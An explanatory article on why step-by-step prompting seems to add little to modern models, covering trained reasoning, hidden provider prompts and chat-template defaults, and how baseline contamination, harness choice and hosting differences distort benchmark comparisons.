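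A direct prompt may not prevent reasoning either. In Anthropic's testing, Claude Fable 5.1 usually followed instructions such as "answer directly without deliberating". Similar instructions didn't stop Claude Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. The model might still respond with a single number, as the tester asked, after a long chain of thought in a separate channel.

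Two older ways of forcing a direct answer have also stopped working on Claude Fable 5.2. The first is to write the start of the model's reply, which is the closest equivalent of Kojima and colleagues' direct prompt for a chat model. The API now rejects such requests for all Claude models from version 4.6 onwards. The second is to cap the response at a few tokens. Thinking counts towards the cap, so the model can reach the limit before it writes any answer. A tester would then record a blank response, which looks like a failure to solve the problem.

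Turning off reasoning, where a model allows it, may not remove all of it. When a developer sets Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking budget to zero, the API returns no thoughts, but Google Cloud warns that "reasoning-style text" might still appear in the visible response. The setting controls the separate thinking channel, and the model can still write steps in its answer, as ChatGPT did in 2023.

### Scores with reasoning off and on

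The best evidence on what trained-in reasoning adds comes from tests that change only the reasoning setting on a single model. Lehmann and colleagues ran such a test on Qwen3 and found that reasoning helped. Gema and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 the same way and found that long reasoning hurt its performance on the fruit-counting questions.

Tests like these measure something slightly different from the 2022 experiments. Developers train a reasoning model extensively to answer after a long chain-of-thought, and perhaps much less to answer without one. Its score with reasoning off could therefore be lower than that of a similar model trained to answer directly, which would make reasoning look more valuable than it is. If the model still writes reasoning steps in its visible answer with reasoning off, the comparison makes reasoning look less valuable than it is. The two scores alone can't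 show which effect is larger.

Testers can't make even this comparison with Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra. They can compare low effort with high effort, but that measures only the value of additional reasoning. If a problem takes just a few steps of reasoning, the model may solve it at both levels. The difference would then be zero, even though the model couldn't have solved the problem without reasoning.

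### What providers now advise

Providers now treat step-by-step prompting as a technique for models that aren't already reasoning. Anthropic describes it as a fallback for when thinking is off. When thinking is on, it recommends a general instruction such as "think thoroughly" over a detailed plan, because the model's own reasoning is often better than what a person would prescribe. It still recommends worked examples, which can influence how the model reasons in its separate thinking channel. Few-shot prompting of the kind Wei and colleagues introduced has therefore remained more relevant than the single-sentence prompt from Kojima and colleagues.

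OpenAI's prompting advice for GPT-6 covers when the model should ask for permission, how it should write, how much it should delegate to other agents and how thoroughly it should test code. It doesn't mention step-by-step prompts. Developers control the amount of reasoning through the effort level.

Google recommends matching the amount of thinking to the task. It suggests that thinking could be off for looking up a fact or sorting emails, while competition mathematics and difficult programming need a lot of it. This broadly agrees with Sprague and colleagues' results. In a personal blog post about moving from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3, Thomas Chong suggests replacing elaborate chain-of-thought prompts with the high thinking level, though this is a tip and not a test result.

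These recommendations come without scores comparing the two kinds of prompt, so they are weaker evidence than the Wharton study. But they are consistent with its finding that reasoning models gain little from the extra instruction, and the companies have tested their own models far more than outsiders can.

Anthropic warns that some Claude models might decline a prompt that asks them to write out their reasoning in the reply, and "reasoning extraction" is one of Claude Fable 5.2's refusal categories. A tester who marked such refusals as wrong answers would find that step-by-step prompting lowered accuracy on questions the model could have solved.

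## What providers add to the prompt

A model that works through a problem without being asked may have learned to do so in training, or it may be following a provider's instruction that the tester never saw. The response looks much the same either way, because the tester sees only the question and the worked answer.

### The hidden-prompting hypothesis

Hidden prompting is when a provider adds instructions to the model's input that the person running the test doesn't see or didn't write. The hypothesis is that a step-by-step prompt adds little to a commercial model because the provider already supplies such an instruction unseen. For this to explain a missing gain, four things have to be true of the same model and interface:

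1. The provider adds text to the model's input.
2. That text asks the model to reason.
3. The text reaches the interface the tester used, such as the app or the API.
4. The text explains the missing gain better than training does.

A second request to reason seems to add little to a first. For example, adding Kojima and colleagues' sentence "Let's think step by step" made almost no difference on MultiArith when the prompt already contained worked examples.

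An early version of the hypothesis appears in Finxter's *The ChatGPT Prompt Hack*, a blog post about ChatGPT with GPT-4. The blogger noticed that ChatGPT already answered in steps and that adding the chain-of-thought sentence didn't seem to help, and concluded that OpenAI was inserting it behind the interface. The post calls this a theory, and its evidence is a few pairs of responses that the blogger compared by eye. One pair is evidence against the theory, because when asked for a Python script that guesses a user's IQ, ChatGPT listed its steps first only when the prompt contained the sentence.

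The idea seems to have stayed informal, and papers that discuss the missing gain tend to attribute it to training instead. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) found that step-by-step prompting didn't significantly improve small models. Recent models often responded to a direct question with phrases like "Let's break this down into steps", which the paper attributes to pretraining. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) argues that once a model has learned good reasoning patterns, extra structure in the prompt can interfere with them, so a prompt that suits GPT-4o may not suit GPT-5.

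Neither observation distinguishes between the two explanations. A model with a hidden instruction would also offer to break the problem down, and extra structure could clash with a hidden instruction as easily as with a trained habit. Chen and colleagues came closest to the hidden-prompt hypothesis in 2023, when they suggested that ChatGPT had memorized an instruction to reason, but they attributed that instruction to the training data rather than the live prompt.

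*ConSCompF* (2025), which presents a method for measuring how similar different models' outputs are, notes that testers can't always change the system prompt of a closed commercial model.

### The step-by-step line in the Claude app

The clearest documented case is the Claude app in 2024. Anthropic keeps an archive of the app's system prompts, and all four versions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet include an instruction to work step by step before answering any problem in mathematics or logic, or any other that calls for a methodical approach. The developer and blogger Simon Willison (2024) described this in *Anthropic Release Notes* as chain-of-thought built into the system prompt.

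Anyone who typed a GSM8K problem into the app while that line was in place was therefore using a step-by-step prompt, whether or not they wrote one. Later versions of the prompt also required written steps on two narrower tasks. The model had to put a number after each letter or word when counting them, and to write out the constraints first when given a familiar puzzle.

The prompt for Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller model in the app from the same period, has no equivalent of the general line. The instruction also didn't last, and the table follows it through later prompts. *Evolution of Claude System Prompts*, a timeline by the GitHub user jsynowiec, is the source for some of the dates.

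| Model | Date of prompt | Does it ask the model to think before answering? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | From July 2024 | Yes, for mathematics, logic and similar problems |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | Only when counting words, letters or characters |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Only when a user says it has made a mistake |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | No |
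| Claude Opus 5 | November 2026 | No |

The last row comes from Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026). Step-by-step reasoning appears in that prompt only once, as a tip Claude can give users who want to write better prompts.

The timing suggests that training made the line unnecessary. Anthropic narrowed it in the prompt for Sonnet 3.7, which the prompt describes as a reasoning model with an extended thinking mode for paying users. Anthropic has also shortened the prompt for Claude Code, its programming tool. In The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, Anthropic's Tariq Shihipar says that more instructions and examples no longer automatically improve the results.

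However, the archive records changes to the prompts without giving reasons, and a deleted line is weak evidence about what a model has learned. In April, Willison (2026) noticed in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that Anthropic had dropped an instruction to avoid words such as "genuinely" and "honestly", and presumed that the new model no longer overused them. The instruction is back in the November prompt for Opus 5.

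A user may also get a different prompt from the published one. For each current model, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search off. Chats with web search on use other versions. A step-by-step instruction could remain in one of those versions, although nothing suggests that it does.

Hidden prompts can also discourage written reasoning. The prompt for Sonnet 3.7 included an instruction to give the shortest answer the model could, and the one for Opus 5 includes an instruction to keep responses brief and focused. A model in thinking mode can still reason in a separate channel, but a model without that mode can reason only in its visible reply. A step-by-step prompt might help such a model more in the app than through the API, because in the app it would also counteract the instruction to be brief.

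Most published tests probably didn't include any of this text. Anthropic says that its updates to the app prompts don't apply to the API, and researchers who need thousands of answers normally use the API. The 2024 line can explain why someone typing questions into the Claude app saw no benefit from asking for steps, but it can't explain the same result for a researcher using the API.

The choice between the app and the API can also affect safety results. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, the safety instructions in the app's system prompt helped the model handle harmful requests better than it did through the API with no system prompt.

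### Messages added in the API

A model called through an API may receive text that the developer didn't write. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) describes asking GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API. The model correctly answered 15 August 2025. When he added his own system prompt telling it to speak French, it gave the same date in French.

This is good evidence that the input contained something other than Willison's text, because a model can't learn today's date in training. His system prompt evidently didn't replace whatever message contained the date. The test doesn't reveal the rest of that message.

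Users have circulated what they say is the wording. Willison quotes one version, which he suspects is accurate but couldn't confirm. It sets the length of the final answer at 3 on a scale from 1 to 10 and includes the line "Juice: 64", which may control how much the model reasons. *TO OPENAI*, a complaint on OpenAI's developer forum, gives another version, with the date, the model's knowledge cutoff, and an instruction to avoid heavy formatting unless the developer asks for it. The two versions share a sentence about the API, which makes that part more believable. But they also have the same date, so they may not be independent.

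Neither version includes an instruction to reason step by step. If the "Juice" number does set the amount of reasoning, it works very differently from "Let's think step by step". GPT-3 could follow that sentence because people write such things to each other. The number 64 would have meant nothing to GPT-3. It could affect GPT-5 only if OpenAI had trained the model to respond to it. The hidden text would then be adjusting a trained ability, so it would not be an alternative to training as an explanation for that ability.

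The reported length setting might not reduce reasoning either. According to the circulated wording, it applies to the final answer, not the analysis before it, and any length the developer requests overrides it. It could still matter to someone who judges a model by the steps shown in its reply.

The formatting instruction could affect a score without changing the reasoning. It reportedly discourages LaTeX, the notation mathematicians use to typeset formulas. Some scoring programs look for the final answer inside a LaTeX box. If a tester's prompt didn't ask for the box, the model might solve the problem but the program might not find the answer.

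Willison also presumes that the hidden message takes precedence over the developer's, and the forum post contains a complaint about the same thing. If so, a model could follow the provider's instruction instead of a tester's direct prompt whenever the two conflict. But this is an inference, and nothing in the reported wording conflicts with a request to answer directly.

Willison asked OpenAI to document the message because developers can't otherwise know everything that goes into the model. OpenAI does document the effort level. The date test used GPT-5 in 2025, so it doesn't show what OpenAI adds to requests for its current GPT-6 models.

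### Default instructions in chat templates

A chat template can add an instruction even when the model runs on the tester's own computer. If the conversation doesn't start with a system prompt, the template can insert a default one.

Qwen2.5-Math, a family of mathematics models from the Chinese company Alibaba, is the usual example. Its default template reportedly includes an instruction to reason step by step. If that is right, and the default works in the usual way, the same bare question could reach the model in three forms:

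| What the tester does | What the model reads besides the question |
|---|---|
| Applies the template and writes no system prompt | The instruction to reason step by step |
| Applies the template and writes "You are a helpful assistant" | That sentence, with no instruction to reason |
| Sends the question without the template | Nothing, not even the markers it expects |

A tester could therefore remove the step-by-step instruction by adding a system prompt that seems unrelated to reasoning. Someone comparing the first two rows might conclude that politeness makes the model worse at mathematics. The third row isn't a clean baseline either, because chat models do much worse without their usual markers.

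The same issue affects any condition that a researcher labels "no prompt". *ConSCompF* compared three small models, Phi3.5-mini, Qwen2.5 and Gemma2, using five system prompt setups, including one with no prompt and one with "You are a helpful AI assistant." The no-prompt setup is empty only if the model's template doesn't add a default system prompt.

Qwen2.5-Math is the best case for the hypothesis in one respect, because its default template can add this instruction to the prompt in the kind of test researchers run. But anyone can download the template, read the instruction, delete it and run the test again. A model built for mathematics has also very likely seen many worked solutions in training, so it might keep writing out steps without the instruction.

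### Rewriting, reminders and routing

A provider can also change the user's words before they reach the model. The best evidence on the effects comes from image generation. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) reports an experiment in which participants wrote prompts for one of three systems: OpenAI's DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3 with the prompts passed on word for word, or DALL-E 3 with revised prompts.

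The group whose prompts went through unchanged did significantly better than both other groups. The group with rewritten prompts did not do significantly better than the group using the older model. Rewriting seems to have cancelled much of the benefit of a better model, although the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove the two groups did equally well.

A provider could easily rewrite text questions in a similar way, for example by adding "explain your reasoning" to each one. The image experiment shows that rewriting can change results, but it isn't evidence that any provider adds such a phrase.

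The Opus 5 prompt describes text that Anthropic may add to users' messages. One reminder is meant to help the model keep following its instructions in a long conversation. Other reminders and warnings may be added when an automatic filter is triggered, for example by a question about computer security. The names of these filter-triggered messages refer to images, cybersecurity, ethics and intellectual property, and none suggests a request to reason. Asking each test question in a new conversation should avoid the long-conversation reminder.

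Providers can also route a question to a different model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that Claude Opus 4.8 would answer queries on some topics instead, as a safeguard against misuse. By November, the substitute was Opus 5. The two Opus models have different default reasoning settings in the API, so the switch could also change how much reasoning a redirected question gets.

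Anthropic says the safeguards redirect queries in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The share could be much higher for a test about biology or cybersecurity, where Fable 5.2 has additional safety measures. GPQA Diamond, for example, includes biology questions. If the safeguards redirect the same questions in both conditions, the measured CoT gain will partly be the substitute model's. If the wording of one prompt triggers the safeguards more often, the comparison will be between different mixtures of models.

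### Which prompts are public

In April 2026, Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts for its chat products. This may be slightly too strong, since xAI began posting prompts for its Grok chatbot on GitHub in May 2025. Anthropic's archive goes back to July 2024 and includes old versions, which makes it possible to trace the step-by-step instruction from one model to the next.

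The archive also shows that Anthropic updated the Opus 5 prompt on 30 October 2026 and again ten days later, on 9 November. A tester who used the app before and after either update would have mixed two prompts in one experiment, and nothing in the app's responses would have revealed it.

Even Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code or for Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, according to Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*. The prompts it does publish omit the descriptions of tools, such as web search, that the app gives the model. Willison reports that the model also receives further instructions depending on which features are on, including memory and file creation. That report relies on the model's own account of its input, so the details are less certain than the published prompts.

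Open-weight models are easier to check because a tester who runs one locally can read the template and print the exact text that the model receives. With a closed model, the tester has to rely on the provider's description. Even if the provider says that its app's prompt doesn't apply to the API, the API may still add other text.

### Hidden instructions compared with training

Each of the first three premises is true of some commercial or open model, but the hypothesis holds only if all three are true of the same model.

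| System | Does the provider add text? | Does the text ask for reasoning? | Would a typical test include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the app, 2024 | Yes | Yes, on suitable problems | No, because most tests use the API |
| Claude Opus 5 in the app, 2026 | Yes | Not in the published version | No |
| GPT-5 through the API, 2025 | Yes, at least the date | Not in the reported wording, which is unconfirmed | Yes |
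| Qwen2.5-Math with its default template | Reportedly | Reportedly | Yes, if the tester applies the template and adds no system prompt |

Only Qwen2.5-Math might meet all three conditions. The hypothesis is usually about closed commercial models such as ChatGPT, but researchers don't test those models in the cases where the provider's prompt is known to include an instruction to reason.

For the fourth premise, the two explanations lead to different predictions. If the app's instruction caused Claude 3.5 Sonnet to reason, the model should have answered more abruptly without it. But in the Wharton study, which almost certainly used the API, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other ordinary models usually reasoned briefly when given only the question. The app's instruction probably just made Claude 3.5 Sonnet do this more consistently.

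ChatGPT's results from 2023 are also hard to explain with a general hidden instruction. If OpenAI had been adding "Let's think step by step" to every request, the model should have written out steps on every kind of problem. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it did so on school arithmetic but not when tracking swapped objects. Asking for steps greatly improved its accuracy on that task and on joining the last letters of words, which would be surprising if the prompt already included the instruction.

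A narrower instruction could fit those results better. The Claude app's instruction covered only certain kinds of problem, and OpenAI could have used one that mentioned only mathematics. A provider's instruction might also have less effect than the same words from the user. Training is still the better explanation, because a model trained on many worked solutions to school arithmetic would write them for arithmetic first. It also explains why ChatGPT copied the unusual bracket notation from GSM8K's training solutions.

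Models can also reason without any instruction, as Wang and Zhou showed with a version of PaLM 2 whose whole input they controlled.

Sometimes neither explanation is needed, because the task may not benefit from a better prompt. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on two Claude models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Most made almost no difference to forecasting accuracy. Mentioning base rates, or how often similar events have happened before, helped slightly, while encouraging Bayesian reasoning made forecasts considerably worse. Llama's weights are public, so a tester can run it without a provider's prompt. If a hidden request to reason were the only thing masking the value of these prompts, we would expect them to work well on Llama. The study's overall finding shows no sign of this, though the study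 didn't test it directly.

The hypothesis has also become less relevant as providers have built reasoning into their models. A hidden instruction to reason step by step would add very little to a model such as Claude Opus 5.5, because Anthropic doesn't let developers turn off its thinking.

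## How hidden reasoning and hidden prompts distort comparisons

Trained habits and hidden instructions can both make a model reason in answers that are meant to contain no reasoning. This baseline contamination makes the measured CoT gain smaller than the real benefit of reasoning.

### How contamination shrinks the gain

Suppose a model gets d percent of questions right when it doesn't reason and r percent when it does. In the baseline, a share h of its answers involve reasoning, whether or not the tester can see it. In the step-by-step condition, the share is c. Each condition is then a mixture of the two kinds of answer:

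baseline accuracy = (1 − h)d + hr = d + h(r − d)

step-by-step accuracy = (1 − c)d + cr = d + c(r − d)

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

measured CoT gain = (c − h)(r − d)

The measured benefit of reasoning is the real benefit, r − d, multiplied by c − h. In a hypothetical model with d = 45 and r = 75, reasoning adds 30 points. The step-by-step prompt always produces reasoning, so c = 1. The table shows what a tester would measure.

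| Baseline answers that involve reasoning (h) | Baseline accuracy (%) | Measured gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45 | 30 |
| 25% | 52.5 | 22.5 |
| 50% | 60 | 15 |
| 90% | 72 | 3 |
| 100% | 75 | 0 |

Real scores can come close to the 90% row. On date questions in 2023, ChatGPT scored 24.6 points higher when asked for steps than when it answered directly, but only 2.7 points higher than when given the bare question. The formula gives that 2.7-point gain if ChatGPT reasoned in about 89% of its answers to the bare question.

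The measured gain can be negative even when reasoning helps. If the model reasons in 80% of its step-by-step answers but in 90% of its baseline answers, then c − h is −0.1 and the 30-point benefit shows up as a 3-point loss.

A tester who knew c and h could recover the real gain by dividing the measured gain by c − h. But if c is 100% and h is 90%, this multiplies both the measured gain and its margin of error by ten. A measured gain of 3 points, give or take 3, would then be consistent with a real gain of anywhere from 0 to 60 points. Detecting a 3-point gain also takes roughly 100 times as many questions as detecting a 30-point gain.

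### When models reason mainly where it helps

The formula assumes that reasoning helps equally wherever it occurs. To see what happens when it doesn't, suppose half the questions on a test are calculations and the other half only require recalling a fact.

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | Benefit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations | 20 | 80 | 60 |
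| Recall | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| All | 45 | 75 | 30 |

Suppose the totals are the same as before, but the model reasons without being asked on every calculation and never on recall. Half of its baseline answers involve reasoning, so the formula predicts a measured gain of 15 points. But the baseline scores 80% on calculations and 70% on recall, which averages 75%, so the measured gain is zero. If the model reasoned only on the recall questions, h would still be 50%, but the measured gain would be the full 30 points.

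With c = 1, the exact result is

measured CoT gain = (1 − h)(r − d) − covariance

The covariance measures how much the model tends to reason on the questions where reasoning helps. It is 15 points when the model reasons only on calculations.

Real models are probably closer to that case than to the opposite one. ChatGPT wrote out steps for school arithmetic without being asked, most Claude models with adaptive thinking skip the thinking on easy questions, and reinforcement learning makes reasoning more common where it leads to correct answers. The simple formula therefore probably understates the damage.

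The measured gain can also overstate how much comes from adding reasoning, because unprompted reasoning may be worse than the reasoning a tester asks for. If answers with brief unprompted steps are right 70% of the time instead of 75%, the baseline in the 90% row scores 67.5% and the measured gain is 7.5 points. Of these, 4.5 come from better reasoning in answers that already had some, and only 3 from adding reasoning to answers that had none.

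### How a ranking can reverse

Contamination does more harm when it affects one model and not another. The numbers in the next table are also invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without reasoning (d) | 45% | 60% |
| Accuracy with reasoning (r) | 75% | 80% |
| Baseline answers that involve reasoning (h) | 90% | 0% |
| Score in the "no reasoning" column | 72% | 60% |
| Score in the step-by-step column | 75% | 80% |
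| Measured CoT gain | 3 points | 20 points |
| Real benefit of reasoning | 30 points | 20 points |

Model B is better than model A both with and without reasoning. But A leads by 12 points in the "no reasoning" column because most of its answers there involve reasoning. The tester would also conclude that B benefits much more from reasoning than A, when the opposite is true.

The comparison between models is confounded because they differ in both ability and how often they reason in the baseline, and a single score can't separate the two. Model A scores higher than B when it reasons in more than half of its baseline answers. If both models reasoned in the same share of baseline answers, B would score higher whatever that share was.

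The problem became practical with the first reasoning models. ARC Prize, which runs a series of reasoning tests, objected in *OpenAI o1 results* that OpenAI had fixed how much o1 thought and hidden the details from developers. It argued that testers now had to compare how much computation two systems used as well as their output. Reasoning settings have since given developers some control, but one company's "medium" may involve less thinking than another's.

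### Changes during a study

A provider can also change the system between runs. Suppose the invented model with d = 45 and r = 75 reasons in 20% of its baseline answers before the provider edits a hidden prompt, and in 90% afterwards. The baseline score rises from 51% to 72%, while the step-by-step score stays at 75%. A team that tested before the edit could correctly report a gain of 24 points, and a team that tested after it could correctly report a gain of 3.

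An edit to the hidden prompt can distort the comparison even if it has nothing to do with reasoning. If the edit raises every score by 5 points, and a tester runs the baseline before it and the step-by-step condition after it, the measured gain will be 5 points too high. If the tester runs them in the other order, the gain will be 5 points too low.

Providers can edit their prompts as little as ten days apart, as happened with the Claude app's prompt for Opus 5. OpenAI adds a date to some API requests, and that date changes every day. Even the date might affect responses slightly. Willison (2023) posted an experiment in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote code for the same task under a system prompt that gave the month as either May or December. The December responses were about 5% shorter on average, across 477 responses for each month. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but the experiment covers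 one task and an old model, and shorter code isn't necessarily worse.

### Side effects of hidden text

Hidden text can change a score even if it doesn't mention reasoning. In February 2026, a developer reported a case on OpenAI's forum in a post called *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*. The developer was testing whether models could choose the best date to schedule something. The test used search results from a fixed day, so each model had to treat that day as the present.

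In a simplified check, the developer told four models to act as if it were 6 February 2026 and asked them for the date. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash answered 6 February, but GPT-5 mini answered 12 February. According to its notes, the developer's instruction conflicted with a system message that gave the later date, and the model followed the system message.

In the full test, GPT-5 mini might therefore look bad at scheduling only because it was using a different date. As the developer pointed out, the test would partly measure how each model handles conflicting dates. The gap between the dates would also grow every day, because the search results stay fixed while the hidden date advances. In Willison's earlier date test, his system prompt didn't contradict the hidden date. The forum post adds a case where the two conflicted directly and the model followed the hidden date, but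 it gives only one answer per model, so it can't show how often this happens.

A reply in the same thread quotes what its writer says is the current hidden message, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed the wording. The quoted text includes "Be concise and information-dense" and reserves extended explanations for when someone requests them. Like the Claude app's instructions to be brief, this default could suppress visible steps when the reasoning channel is off. If it lowered h from 90% to 30% in the first example, the measured gain over a default prompt would rise from 3 points to 21. The gain over a direct prompt would change much less, since a direct prompt already asks for a short answer.

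The user who wrote the reply also claims that GPT-5.2 still does some reasoning when a developer sets reasoning to "none", and that the API leaves this reasoning out of its token count until it passes 128 tokens. This claim is unconfirmed. If it is right, a tester could choose "none", see a count of zero and still have a baseline that includes reasoning. A chain of thought for a school arithmetic problem usually fits in 128 tokens.

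Extra text can also stop the scoring program from finding the answer. *Don't tell AI what time it is*, an article on a personal website, reports that adding a timestamp to the prompt lowered accuracy by about 10% in one test, with most of the loss due to formatting. When the task was to label a company's earnings call with one word, such as "positive", a full sentence of explanation could contain the right label and still fail an exact-match check. If this happens more often in the baseline than in the step-by-step condition, step-by-step prompting will appear to improve accuracy even when the model's underlying answers are no better. This may have happened with GPT-4o mini on ARC-Challenge.

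Truncation, where a response reaches its length limit before the model gives an answer, usually hurts the reasoning condition more. In an extreme example from Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026), Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small open model, scored 7.9% with its thinking mode on in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. On 93% of the problems, it repeated itself until it hit a limit of 32,768 tokens. GPT-6 Astra then edited 0.016% of the model's weights, which reduced the share of these responses to 33.1% and raised the score to 48.1%.

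The edit to Qwen seems to have raised its score sixfold mainly by stopping the loops, not by improving its mathematics. With thinking off, which is the model's default, the unedited version already scored between 44% and 52% with the same token limit. On Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely gets stuck in loops, Astra's edits raised the score only from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

Turning on thinking in the unedited Qwen model lowers its score by about 40 points, and a higher limit probably wouldn't help when the model is repeating itself. But this loss isn't evidence that intermediate steps are useless for competition mathematics.

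### Two scores for the same model on ARC-AGI-3

When prompts are hidden, the tester doesn't know the model's full setup, which can greatly affect its score. One example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of small interactive games with no stated rules or goals. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in one known setup and 70.3% in another.

The setups differ in the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off.

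OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every move in the official harness, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and condensed the history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* later found a similar effect with the next generation of models.

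The harness also changes the apparent value of extra reasoning. These are ARC Prize's scores for GPT-6 Astra:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |

Going from low to max effort adds 45.2 points in the Standard harness and 0.6 points with the Provider Adapter. Part of the difference is a ceiling effect, but thinking hard before each move also plausibly helps more when the model has to start again every time.

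The "none" row may not be a baseline without reasoning. OpenAI's guide lists "low" as the lowest level for GPT-6 Astra, so "none" may mean that ARC Prize sent no setting and the model used its default. The "none" score is also closer to the score for medium effort than to the one for low. If "none" did mean no reasoning, then a little reasoning would halve the score in the Standard harness, which would be strange.

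Which model ranks first can also depend on the harness. The next table combines Faisal's figures with those in ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list of scores.

| Model | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the Standard harness, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the Provider Adapter. The list doesn't label the setup for Fable's 97.7%, but the other two models' figures on the list match their Provider Adapter scores, so Fable's very probably comes from the Provider Adapter too.

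Unlabelled scores can also exaggerate progress. In the same column, the list shows GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, a rise of 92 points. The July score comes from the Standard harness, where GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%, so the like-for-like rise was about 55 points, which is still very large. The other 37 points came from the change of setup. ARC Prize published both of GPT-6 Astra's scores on launch day, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, so anyone who looked could make the correction.

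### One open model on different hosts

Companies can run the same weights of an open-weight model on their own machines, so any consistent difference in their results comes from how they serve the model. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* tracks one such model, which OpenAI released in August 2025, across 15 hosts. On each host, Artificial Analysis runs GPQA Diamond 16 times and AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, 32 times.

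Soon after OpenAI released GPT-OSS, Amazon's Bedrock service trailed the leading host by 6.3 points on GPQA Diamond, 10 on AIME and 4.9 on IFBench, a test of following instructions. ndurner collected these figures in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* and noted that a different host led on each test and that the scores later improved. Willison (2025) reported in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* that AIME had the widest spread. In a warning included in ndurner's *OpenAI GPT-OSS open weights model released*, OpenAI's Romain Huet attributed the variation to differences in how hosts had implemented the model.

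Some of the GPQA gap could be chance, but chance is a poor explanation for a 10-point gap over 32 runs. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond under different prompts and temperatures (which control how random the output is). With only 198 questions, those differences weren't statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when nothing changed. But Artificial Analysis averages many runs, which removes much of that noise.

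Another open model, Kimi K2, had the same problem. Its developer, Moonshot, compared other hosts with its own API. The blogger Chaudhary reports that similarity was as low as about 50% on some hosts but later improved. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, has introduced special endpoints because hosts that serve the same model behave differently.

Gaps of 5 to 10 points are larger than most effects testers now look for. In the Wharton study, asking reasoning models to answer step by step changed their average accuracy by about 3 points. If a routing service sent the baseline questions to one host and the step-by-step questions to another, the difference between hosts could easily hide a gain of that size or produce a false one.

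### Baselines that are too low

Hidden reasoning makes a baseline too high, but careless testing often makes it too low, and then almost any method seems to work. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular reinforcement learning papers and found this pattern of low baselines. Some of the papers reported that models got better at mathematics even when the training rewarded them at random.

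One of the papers reported that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, from a starting score of about 49%. Three other research groups had measured the untrained model at about 64%. Compared with that score, the trained model's roughly 70% would be an improvement of only about 6 points. In several of the papers, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when measured properly.

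Chandak and colleagues suggest that poor answer formats, unreliable extraction, unsuitable sampling temperatures, output limits and a lack of examples in the prompt lowered the scores in the papers. Training could then raise the score just by teaching the model to put its answer where the program can extract it, and a better prompt would do the same without training.

A commenter on the post pointed out that the critics took the trained models' scores from the original papers but the baselines from elsewhere. If better testing would have added 15 points to the trained models' scores as well, the original gains would still stand. The critics agreed that someone should test both versions the same way, but said that as far as they knew, the trained models hadn't been released. So the random-reward gain may be anywhere from about 6 points to the reported 21. The criticism shows that the evidence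 was inadequate, but it doesn't show that the effect was absent.

Low baselines may not fully explain these odd results either. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) links the conflicting findings to how well a model suits the task before training.

### Testing the model or the served system

Someone could object that these distortions matter little in practice, because people use ChatGPT or Claude with everything the provider adds to the model, so testers should measure the whole product. OpenAI makes a version of this argument about ARC-AGI-3, recommending that people rely on tests that use the same settings as its products because those best match real use.

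The objection is right for someone choosing or using a product. Suppose they are deciding whether to add "think step by step" to prompts in an app whose model already reasons in 90% of its answers. In the first example, adding it gains 3 points, and the 30-point figure is irrelevant to their decision. Removing the provider's instructions would make the test less useful to them.

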